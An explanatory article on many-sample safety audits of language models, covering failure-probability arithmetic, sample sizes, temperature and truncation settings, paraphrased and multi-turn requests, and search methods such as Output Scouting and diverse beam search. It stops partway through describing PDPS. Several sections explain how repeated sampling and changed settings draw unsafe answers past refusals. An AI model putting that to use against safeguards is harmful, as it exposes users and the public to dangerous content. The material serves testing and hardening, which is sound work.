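# Using many-sample audits to find and fix rare unsafe outputs in language models

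## Why a model that refuses once can fail later

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, with some chance in the choice of each piece, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different tries. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and in many safety tests they check whether the training worked by reading one answer per prompt. In a many-sample audit, testers draw hundreds or thousands of answers to each prompt and look for unsafe ones. The extra work is worthwhile because safety training makes unsafe answers rare but not impossible, and a model that answers millions of prompts a day will still produce some.

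### How a model picks an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes scores for the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each answer is therefore one draw from a probability distribution over all the answers the model could give to that prompt, including refusals in many wordings, half-helpful answers, full compliance and nonsense.

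Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so its output doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, greedy decoding starts with the refusal every time, just as it would at 99.99%.

Temperature changes the odds before an answer is drawn. The software divides every score by the temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a prompt has just two possible openings, a refusal at 99% and compliance at 1%. At T = 1, the model's own odds of 99 to 1 in favor of refusal are unchanged. At T = 0.5, the odds are squared to 9,801 to 1, and compliance drops to about 0.01%. At T = 2, the odds fall to their square root, about 10 to 1, and compliance rises to about 9%. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero, so it is also called temperature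 0. Plain sampling means drawing answers independently from the model's own distribution.

In practice, greedy decoding gives a nearly fixed answer. Computers round their sums, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between tries for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, though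 some of that is noise in the labels. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%.

### What safety training changes

Safety training makes refusals more likely and unsafe answers less likely. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) states this formally: after training, the total probability of all unsafe answers to a harmful prompt is far smaller than that of the safe ones. But the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so under plain sampling every answer, including an unsafe one, remains possible. Only a rule that removes unlikely tokens before the draw can exclude an answer entirely. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most likely tokens.

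Safety training changes the start of an answer more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that lacked the training, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 instructions. The two differed most in the first few tokens, where a refusal would normally begin. If an answer happens to get past those tokens without a refusal, the training does much less to prevent the rest. Newer methods also affect later tokens. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that a model will begin to comply later in its answer.

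A model can refuse several times in a row and still have some chance of opening its response another way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that the total probability of 22 common refusal openings ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 in five models. The remaining probability includes refusals worded differently and harmless evasions, but it could also include unsafe answers that a single greedy response would never reveal.

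### Failure probability and the number of tries

The failure probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is unsafe. Changing the model, prompt or settings can change p. In large audits, a classifier or language model, called a judge, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The judge sometimes mislabels answers, which matters more as the number of answers grows.

Suppose p stays the same on every try and the tries are independent. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p. All of N answers are safe with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one unsafe answer is whatever is left:

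1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance of at least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 64 | 0.64% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

While N times p is well below one, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is roughly N times p, so doubling the tries doubles it. After that, the chance rises more slowly. Ten thousand tries at 1 in 10,000 produce one unsafe answer on average, but 37% of such sets of tries will produce none.

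The same arithmetic applies to a model in use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million prompts a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe answer. That model produces one unsafe answer a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days. They note that people already send language models billions of prompts a day.

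The usual summary of a many-sample test is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the share of test prompts with at least one answer judged unsafe among N tries. N, the number of answers drawn for each prompt, is the sampling budget. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, but the measure works just as well when nobody is attacking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that ASR@N is a share of prompts and does not directly measure the share of answers that are unsafe. With 100 prompts and 1,000 answers to each, an ASR@1,000 of 50% could come from as few as 50 unsafe answers out of 100,000.

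The formula has to be applied to each prompt separately, and the results then averaged. Using the average failure probability of the whole test set instead can give a badly wrong answer. For example, if ten of 100 prompts have p = 1% and the other ninety have p = 0, the average is 0.1%, and the formula with N = 1,000 gives 63%. The true ASR@1,000 is about 10%, because each of the ten weak prompts is almost certain to fail at least once and the other ninety never fail.

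Output search explores a model's possible answers to a fixed prompt, and its simplest form is drawing more answers. Input search changes the prompt or the conversation to find inputs that lead to unsafe answers. Most safety testing has concentrated on input search. Hajra and colleagues treat the two as complementary. A thorough audit probably needs both, because a prompt that looks safe may have a small p that only repeated sampling reveals, while a slightly different wording may have a large p.

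### Ten thousand answers to each prompt

Angell and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of prompts that a safe model should refuse, and gave them without jailbreaks to five safety-trained open models. Each model gave one greedy answer per prompt and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1, for a total of 3.13 million sampled answers per model. A small language model trained for the benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as unsafe.

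| Model | Prompts with an unsafe greedy answer | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look almost equally safe on greedy answers. Llama-3.1-8B fails on five prompts (1.6%) and Olmo-3-7B on one (0.3%). After 10,000 answers, their failure rates are 74.0% and 17.9%. The greedy test gave very little information about which of these models was more likely to fail under repetition.

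Which of two models is safer can also change with the number of samples. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per prompt, it had given unsafe answers to more prompts than Qwen, and at 10,000 it was ten percentage points worse. This can happen whenever one model has a few prompts with a fairly high probability p of an unsafe answer and another has many prompts with a very low p. To pick the safer model, a developer therefore needs to know how often people will repeat a request, or at least compare the models at several values of N.

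Even 10,000 answers don't settle the matter for the prompts that never failed. A prompt with p = 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing an unsafe answer in a run of that length. (Brute force gets expensive here, and Angell and colleagues mainly use these runs to test a cheaper method, importance sampling.)

A smaller experiment had a similar result under more ordinary settings. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests, unaltered, at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one answer per request, their language-model judge found no unsafe answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. The settings also excluded unlikely tokens before each draw, so that kind of truncation didn't prevent the failures. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra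 failures reveal suppressed behaviour or are a side effect of sampling, such as incoherent text that the judge counts as unsafe. When they read the answers informally themselves, they found unsafe answers for about 42% of the requests, which suggests that most of the failures were real.

These results are hard to reconcile with advice to draw only a few answers. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, agree that a single answer understates the risk, but conclude that about three per prompt capture most of the visible failures. They drew at most five answers per prompt, from very small models. Three answers give a 66% chance of catching a failure that occurs 30% of the time. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the chance is 0.03%, and a curve that stops at five answers would look flat whether or not such failures exist.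 Larsen also recommends small numbers, between one and ten depending on temperature, but to find the label that a model's answers to a prompt *usually* get. For a prompt with 9,999 refusals and one unsafe answer, that label is clearly "refusal".

Failures often appear in fewer samples at higher temperatures. When Hajra and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, the share of prompts with an unsafe answer rose steadily with temperature. Larsen, however, found the lowest share of answers that complied with the request at temperature 1, possibly because the text had become less coherent. Both findings can hold because the first counts prompts with any failure in 64 tries, while the second averages over all answers. The difference is a reason to report the temperature with every result and not to treat a figure from one setting as an estimate for another.

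All the models here are small and open, and Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to the strongest commercial systems in December 2026, which are far more capable and often run behind separate safety classifiers. The formula still applies, so if a commercial system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on some prompt, enough tries will produce a failure.

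### Who runs the audit, and in what order

A tester's options depend mostly on access. A developer has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With those it can choose any temperature, read the probability of each token, start an answer and let the model finish it, switch off the safety classifiers to see what the model does without them, and retrain the model afterwards.

An outside auditor usually has only a paid interface, and the newest ones allow less than older ones did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to omit temperature and the related sampling settings. The interface also returns an error if customers try to write the start of the model's answer. For the previous version, AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer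 forum, a user quotes a similar error message for that family. An auditor can still sample repeatedly at the default setting, which is also what other customers get, but the result describes the model and its classifiers together. The interface marks refusals caused by a classifier blocking a request to Fable 5.1, so the auditor can count them but can't see what the model would have said. Repeated sampling can also be expensive. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, repeating the 10,000-sample experiment with 300-token answers would cost about $38,000, before any reasoning tokens.

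With either kind of access, the tester first decides which prompts and settings to use and how many answers to sample. The tester then searches for unsafe answers, checks that the ones the judge flagged are real, and estimates how often such failures will occur in use. An outside auditor then gives the findings to the developer, who is responsible for repair. The developer can use them for hardening, which is further training meant to make the failures less likely, and can build a filter, a separate classifier that blocks or flags what still gets through. Either can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so the retest needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. These prompts need to come from a held-out set, which the developer has not used for training or tuning, and the retest needs to sample at least as many answers as the search that found the failures.

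## Choosing prompts, settings and sample sizes

The result of a many-sample audit holds only for the prompts, settings and definition of failure that the testers used. They should decide on all three before sampling any answers. Otherwise they can easily end up choosing the definition or temperature that makes the model look safer, and a later retest will have no stable baseline.

### Which harms, and what counts as a failure

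Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This covers both people who want something harmful and people who could be hurt by a bad answer to an innocent question, such as the right dose of a drug. The two cases need different prompts and grading, since the unsafe answer to the dosage question is a wrong number.

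Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety ranking of models on December 1 that covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context. This narrow scope produces fewer borderline answers, which helps when a judge has to label a hundred thousand answers, but a good score does not show how a model handles the harms left out. The ranking also includes harmless requests of the same types, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Testers should also choose the harmless prompts for their later retest at this stage.

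The definition of failure can matter as much as the choice of harms. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from reliability engineering, where engineers run components hot or at high voltage so that weak ones fail sooner. Here the tester samples the same prompts many times and uses temperature as the stress. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model gave 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. A language-model judge sorted the answers into safe, harmful, incoherent and "non-refusal", meaning that the model neither refused clearly nor gave directly harmful instructions. For two of the models at temperature 0, the failure rate depended heavily on which labels counted:

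| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or non-refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, non-refusal or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater's judge was instructed to fail any answer that did not explicitly refuse a harmful prompt, even if the answer was safe and ethical. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that in fields such as biology and cybersecurity "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal", and that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure. For an audit of rare unsafe outputs, harmful content alone is probably the better main definition of "unsafe". If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and one in seven only fails to refuse clearly, a combined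 rate will hide the dangerous ones. Testers can still report the other labels separately.

### Ordinary users or determined misusers

An ordinary user asks once, or perhaps regenerates an answer they didn't like, so the relevant figure is the average failure probability over prompts that resemble real traffic. For determined misusers, who repeat and reword a request until something works, it is ASR@N, with N set to the number of tries they might make.

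Artificial Analysis assumes a user who is motivated to misuse the model. It tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers is reasonable for this purpose, because anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. A company that offers an open model with a safety filter should also test the model and filter together, since that's what its customers will use.

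Experts in the harm being tested should then help write the prompts. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists, political scientists or other experts, depending on the risk, to identify realistic situations and decide what a good response would look like. It also recommends new and varied test data, because a model trained on a public benchmark may recognize the questions. Public benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but a release decision should rest mainly on prompts that can't have been in the model's training data. Auditors should also set aside the held-out set at this stage, before anyone has looked at which prompts fail.

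### The settings that users will get

The main run should use the system as the developer will ship it, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation), the temperature, any rule that cuts off unlikely tokens, the reasoning setting and the safeguards. Small changes to these can have large effects. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking and security company Cisco, tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on. In conversations designed to wear down the model's refusals, attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it. On single prompts, the rates were 34.2% and 24.0%. People using a product built on this model may be unable to tell which setting it uses.

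The effect of temperature is less predictable. In a first trial on Gemma 3N E4B alone, Broadwater found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main experiment, the rate hardly changed between 0 and 0.8 for three of the four models, and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful answers and non-refusals together made up less than two percentage points of that 8%, so most of the drop must have come from fewer incoherent answers. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B at a range of temperatures. ASR@1,000 peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it as the text became incoherent. Raising the temperature can therefore help testers find examples, but only up to a point.

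The failures at temperature 0 show that conservative settings don't guarantee safety. But answers at temperature 0 are nearly fixed, so most of these failures probably come from prompts that fail almost every time. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) contains figures that support this. This shorter paper appears to describe the same experiment, though it gives the number of prompts as about 225. With three answers each at temperature 0, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures, and the average failure rate was 14.4%. The other 18.3% must therefore have failed in about 79% of their answers on average, so a single greedy answer would have caught most of them.

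For the same reason, Broadwater's sampling schedule is poorly suited to audits of rare failures. It takes the most samples at low temperatures, where answers vary least. Broadwater argues that failures are more common at higher temperatures, so fewer samples are needed to find them there, but no model in the main experiment failed meaningfully more often at higher temperatures. Testers looking for rare failures should take most of their samples at the temperature users will get.

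Developers who can switch off their safeguards should do a second run without them to learn what happens when someone gets past them. This run adds risk, especially if the model can act on other computers. Ryan reports that Anthropic hardened its test environments after incidents of its own, and temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

### Single questions or conversations

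Most safety benchmarks give a model one prompt and grade one response. Ryan quotes Anthropic's objection that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal the plan to target vulnerable people.

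Conley and Chang compared the two kinds of test on 15 closed models in May 2026. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to earlier replies. These five models show the range of results:

| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
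| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar failure rates on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in multi-turn conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had one of the higher single-prompt rates and the lowest multi-turn rate. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

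Cisco sells security products for AI systems and says the findings are meant to inform one of them, Cisco AI Defense, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. Conley and Chang chose deliberately hard prompts and tested models without system prompts or content filters, so the rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different tactics and categories of harm, which may explain part of the difference in results, including Nova's surprising result. Each model was also tested in only about 97 conversations, with roughly five attacks in each. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the ranking of the models with rates between 11% and 16% is quite uncertain.

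A study from the Swiss university EPFL, described in Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, also found that attacks spread over several turns consistently succeeded more often than single prompts, and about twice as often for some models. The study tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web browsers, in 176 harmful scenarios.

Testers who sample conversations need to decide what counts as one try. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails a conversation if any response in it is inappropriate, and uses a second model to play the user so that repeated runs can develop differently. Failing the whole conversation makes sense because one unsafe answer is enough to do harm, but it also means that longer conversations fail more often. If every answer had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 4.9% of five-turn conversations would fail, even though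 the model was no more likely to give an unsafe answer in later turns. A fair comparison is therefore between a five-turn conversation and five separate tries at a single prompt. Testers should also report results for the two formats separately, as Anthropic does in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model).

### How many answers to draw

Once the testers have chosen what to test, the sample size follows from the rarest failure they want to catch. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, the chance that all N answers are safe must be at most 5%:

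(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a 99% chance, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure probability | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing one | Answers for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

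A common mistake is to draw only 1,000 answers when looking for a 1-in-1,000 failure, which leaves a 37% chance of finding nothing. These numbers assume plain sampling. Developers with access to the model's weights often need far fewer answers, because they can make failures more likely and then correct for the increase.

### What a run with no failures allows

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure probability when a run finds no failures. If all n answers are safe, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 safe answers, the bound is 0.1%, meaning that a model with a higher failure probability would produce 3,000 safe answers in a row less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true figure is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

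The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The draws are independent. Three thousand copies of one greedy answer amount to a single draw. Broadwater notes that conditions on the server can also link answers to each other, which would make the bound too optimistic.
- Future requests use the same prompts, in the same proportions and with the same settings. A new wording or system prompt can have a quite different failure probability.
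- The judge is perfect. If it misses one unsafe answer in five at random, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. If it never recognizes a certain kind of harm, the run gives no bound for that kind at all.

Even when all three hold, an upper bound of 0.1% still allows for up to 1,000 unsafe answers a day on average if the model receives a million similar requests a day. To lower that bound to one a day, testers would need about three million safe answers in a row. At 300 tokens per answer and the earlier price of $40 per million output tokens, generating them would cost about $36,000, not including the cost of judging them.

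The 0.1% bound applies only to requests similar to the test prompts. If the test prompts are plainly harmful requests and only one request in 1,000 is like them, a million requests a day include 1,000 of that kind, and the bound allows one failure a day among them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. If the developer would tolerate the harm at most once a year, the failure probability at 1,000 such requests a day has to be below 1 in 365,000. Showing that by plain sampling takes about 1.1 million safe answers.

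### More prompts or more answers to each

With a fixed budget, sampling more answers to one prompt leaves fewer for other prompts. The best division depends on what the testers want to know.

For the average failure rate over a large population of prompts, breadth wins. Suppose the testers draw M prompts at random and K answers to each. The variance of their estimate is

V/M + W/(M × K)

where V is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to the next, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which reflects the luck of the draw within each prompt. The total M × K is fixed, so the second term stays the same however they divide the budget. The first shrinks as the number of prompts grows. For example, suppose one prompt in ten has a failure probability of 10% and the rest never fail, for an average of 1%. With 10,000 answers, one each to 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.10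 percentage points. A hundred each to 100 prompts gives 0.31.

Depth is necessary for anything about individual prompts, including ASR@N and the rare failures that a developer wants to find and repair. The table shows what 30,000 answers with no failures would establish, at 95% confidence, under four designs:

| Design | Highest failure probability possible for any tested prompt | Highest possible share of similar, untested prompts that always fail |
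|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 3,000 answers each | 0.1% | 26% |
| 100 prompts, 300 answers each | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 prompts, 30 answers each | 10% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 95% | 0.01% |

All four designs give the same 0.01% bound on the average rate over the tested prompts, so a report that includes only the total number of answers omits most of what a reader needs.

Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and suggested that testers could stop sampling once the estimates settle. This is sensible for failure rates of several percent, which the tested models had, but not for rare failures, which 50 answers will almost always miss.

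Broadwater's comparison of shallow and deep testing also needs some caution because the two tests were scored differently. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Under the paper's own scoring rule, the labels from the 100-answer run would give Gemma about 0.88, so most of the apparent change probably comes from the difference in scoring. More sampling makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, although it does increase the share of prompts with at least one failure.

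Beyer and colleagues studied a related trade-off, how to divide computing between altering a prompt and sampling answers to it. They ran five automated methods of altering prompts against four open models, using 100 harmful requests. Researchers had usually spent almost the whole budget on alterations and then read one greedy answer. Yet a single alteration step took as much computing as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the method. Moving some of the budget to sampling raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computing, or matched the old result with up to 100 times less. Matching it with the least computing took 100 to 200 answers per prompt, and the best number was even higher for more ambitious targets. Sampling more answers also changed how models ranked. Against one method, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per prompt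 but less safe with 50.

These are the largest gains, and they come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to bigger ones. In the experiments, altering the prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate more than sampling more answers did. On unaltered requests, the rate was 46% with 50 answers and 65% with 1,000. With altered prompts, it was 84% with 50 answers.

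Wording can greatly change how often a model gives unsafe answers, even when nobody is trying to trick it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreaks. Rewriting a request often shifted its estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewrite. At those rates, 10,000 answers to the original would have about a 1% chance of including a failure, while ten answers to the rewrite would have an 88% chance. When Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates, unsafe answers did appear after fewer tries.

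This is a strong argument for spending part of any budget on rewording requests. The 19% is the highest of 25 values, so it doesn't describe a typical rewrite, but users will phrase the same request in many ways, and some will happen to choose a bad one. Paraphrases are also much cheaper than new test cases, which need an expert. But they can't replace new test cases, because 25 versions of one request cover only one kind of harm.

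A workable plan for 30,000 answers is to test many prompts briefly and then a few in depth. The testers could write 200 requests in five wordings each and draw ten answers to every version, using 10,000 answers. This would catch 97% of the versions that fail at least 30% of the time. They could then draw 1,000 answers to each of 20 versions, chosen mainly because the harm would be severe or because the model came close to complying in its first answers. If one of these versions fails 0.3% of the time, 1,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For any version chosen because it had already failed, the testers need to estimate the failure rate from new answers alone, since counting the failures that led to its selection would make the rate look too high.

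The budget also has to cover the judge. In Broadwater's experiment, judging an answer took about 900 tokens, as many as generating it. The total cost was still small for these models, at about $0.95 per model for 50 answers to each of 225 prompts, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each.

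## Searching one prompt's possible answers

The simplest way to search a prompt's possible answers is plain sampling, which directly measures how often failures happen. But a well-trained model mostly returns the same refusal in different words. Other methods focus on unusual answers and can find failures with less work, but most of them don't measure how common those failures are.

### Why plain sampling keeps returning refusals

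For a prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 answers contains 999 safe ones on average, most of them refusals. According to *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), repetition adds little variety because the model writes each answer without seeing its earlier ones, so ten tries often produce ten wordings of one idea. Variety is even lower in models trained with reinforcement learning, a common part of safety training.

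Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about safety tests in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, a paper for the 2026 MLSys conference. Their slides show differently worded refusals to one dangerous request, with an unsafe answer only at sample 1,431, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 samples would have missed it.

The repetition costs money to generate and time to read, which matters most when failures are rare and people have to read the answers.

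### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes refusals less dominant, but it also makes every unsuitable token more likely, and a model's vocabulary contains many of them. Suppose that at one point in an answer, one token fits and has a probability of 99.9%, while 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. The chance of drawing an unsuitable token rises from 0.1% to 18% at temperature 1.5 and to 76% at temperature 2. At 18%, a 20-token sentence would contain three or four unsuitable tokens on average, and the model would have to continue from text that no longer makes sense.

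Hajra and colleagues found that their search method's attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rose as temperature increased to 1, then fell at higher temperatures. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with plain sampling.

Removing unlikely tokens before each draw prevents much of the nonsense. In the example above, keeping only the 30 most likely tokens would cut the chance of drawing an unsuitable token at temperature 2 from 76% to about 1%. *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) combined such a cutoff with high temperatures in an early method for finding rare harmful answers. The software drew each answer at an "auxiliary" temperature of up to 10 and recorded how likely the same answer would have been at the model's normal temperature of 0.5. It expressed this likelihood as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which makes long and short answers comparable. After a few answers,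 the software fitted a curve relating auxiliary temperature to likelihood. It then chose each new temperature so that the answers' likelihoods would match a spread the auditor had specified, such as an even spread or one weighted toward unlikely answers.

Bell and Fonseca asked two open models six yes-or-no questions where answering "yes" could do serious harm, such as whether a person can ignore a court summons. Plain sampling and Output Scouting each produced 1,000 answers per question, and people read them. Across the six questions, plain sampling found 27 harmful answers from Llama 3 8B and five from Mistral 7B, while Output Scouting found 155 and 228.

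The comparison doesn't show how much the curve-fitting contributed, because all the plain answers were sampled at temperature 0.5. Sampling at a fixed higher temperature with the same cutoff might have done nearly as well. The extra failures were also much less likely to occur. For Llama and the court summons, harmful answers had an average likelihood score of 0.50 with plain sampling and 0.06 with Output Scouting. For one exact answer of 30 tokens, the maximum length, these scores correspond to probabilities of roughly 10^−9 and 10^−36. Nobody will ever see a particular answer with the lower probability in normal use, although many similar answers could together have a meaningful probability. Output Scouting is therefore a way to collect examples of failures, and the number it finds is a poor guide to how often the shipped model will fail.

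### Settings can make a model look safe

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that attack success rates differed between sampling settings. According to Lin and colleagues, Huang's team suspected that safety training had fitted models too closely to their default settings.

Lin and colleagues used a search method described below to look for unsafe answers that Llama 3.1 8B could give to 128 harmful requests. At the default settings, which included top-p sampling, they found one for 24% of the requests. With top-k sampling, they found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. For 30 requests, they found no unsafe answer at the default settings but found one under every other setting they tried.

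Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 95% and p is 0.9, that token is the only one left. Top-k sampling with k = 5 also keeps the next four most likely tokens, however unlikely they are. Lin and colleagues read the 30 requests as support for Huang and colleagues' suspicion. But the cutoff alone could produce the same pattern, since it blocks an unlikely opening whether or not anyone used the cutoff during training. Either way, a developer who ships an open model can't rely on a protective cutoff, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the cutoff.

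Changing the settings seems to reveal failures mainly where the line between harmful and acceptable is unclear. Larsen sampled 20 answers to each request, across four temperatures, and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the answers got the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 about self-harm.

### Diverse beam search

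Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called beams. At each step, it considers every possible next token for each beam and keeps the extensions with the highest total probability, rather than drawing tokens at random. The surviving beams usually descend from one strong candidate and differ only in small details. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) changed the method to get more varied image captions and translations. It divides the beams into groups and extends the groups one after another at each position. The first group follows ordinary beam search, and every later group is penalized for choosing a token that earlier groups have just used.

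In the simplest version, the software subtracts a constant λ from a token's log-probability for each earlier use. With λ = 1, each use divides the token's effective probability by about 2.7. Suppose a refusal's first token has a probability of 95% and the best alternative has 1%. If each group has one beam, the first five groups will choose the refusal token. For the sixth group, that token's effective probability is 0.64%, so the group will choose the alternative.

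But the alternative is only a different token, and an answer that begins with "Sorry" instead of "I" is still a refusal. A stronger penalty doesn't solve this, and Vijayakumar and colleagues warn that it can produce ungrammatical text. When Hajra and colleagues raised the penalty strength, λ, from 1 to 64 for Llama 2-7B, the attack success rate with 64 beams fell from 0.22 to 0.14, and more of the answers were empty. Even at λ = 1, only about 22 of the 64 answers contained any text. Empty answers may therefore explain some of diverse beam search's poor results in their comparison.

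### How PDPS works

Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), the method that Hajra and colleagues developed, compares answers by meaning instead of by token. It starts many answers, drops those that look redundant while they are still short, and finishes only the rest. To produce 64 answers of up to 512 tokens each, it works as follows:

1. The model writes 1,024 beginnings of 64 tokens each, by plain sampling at temperature 1.
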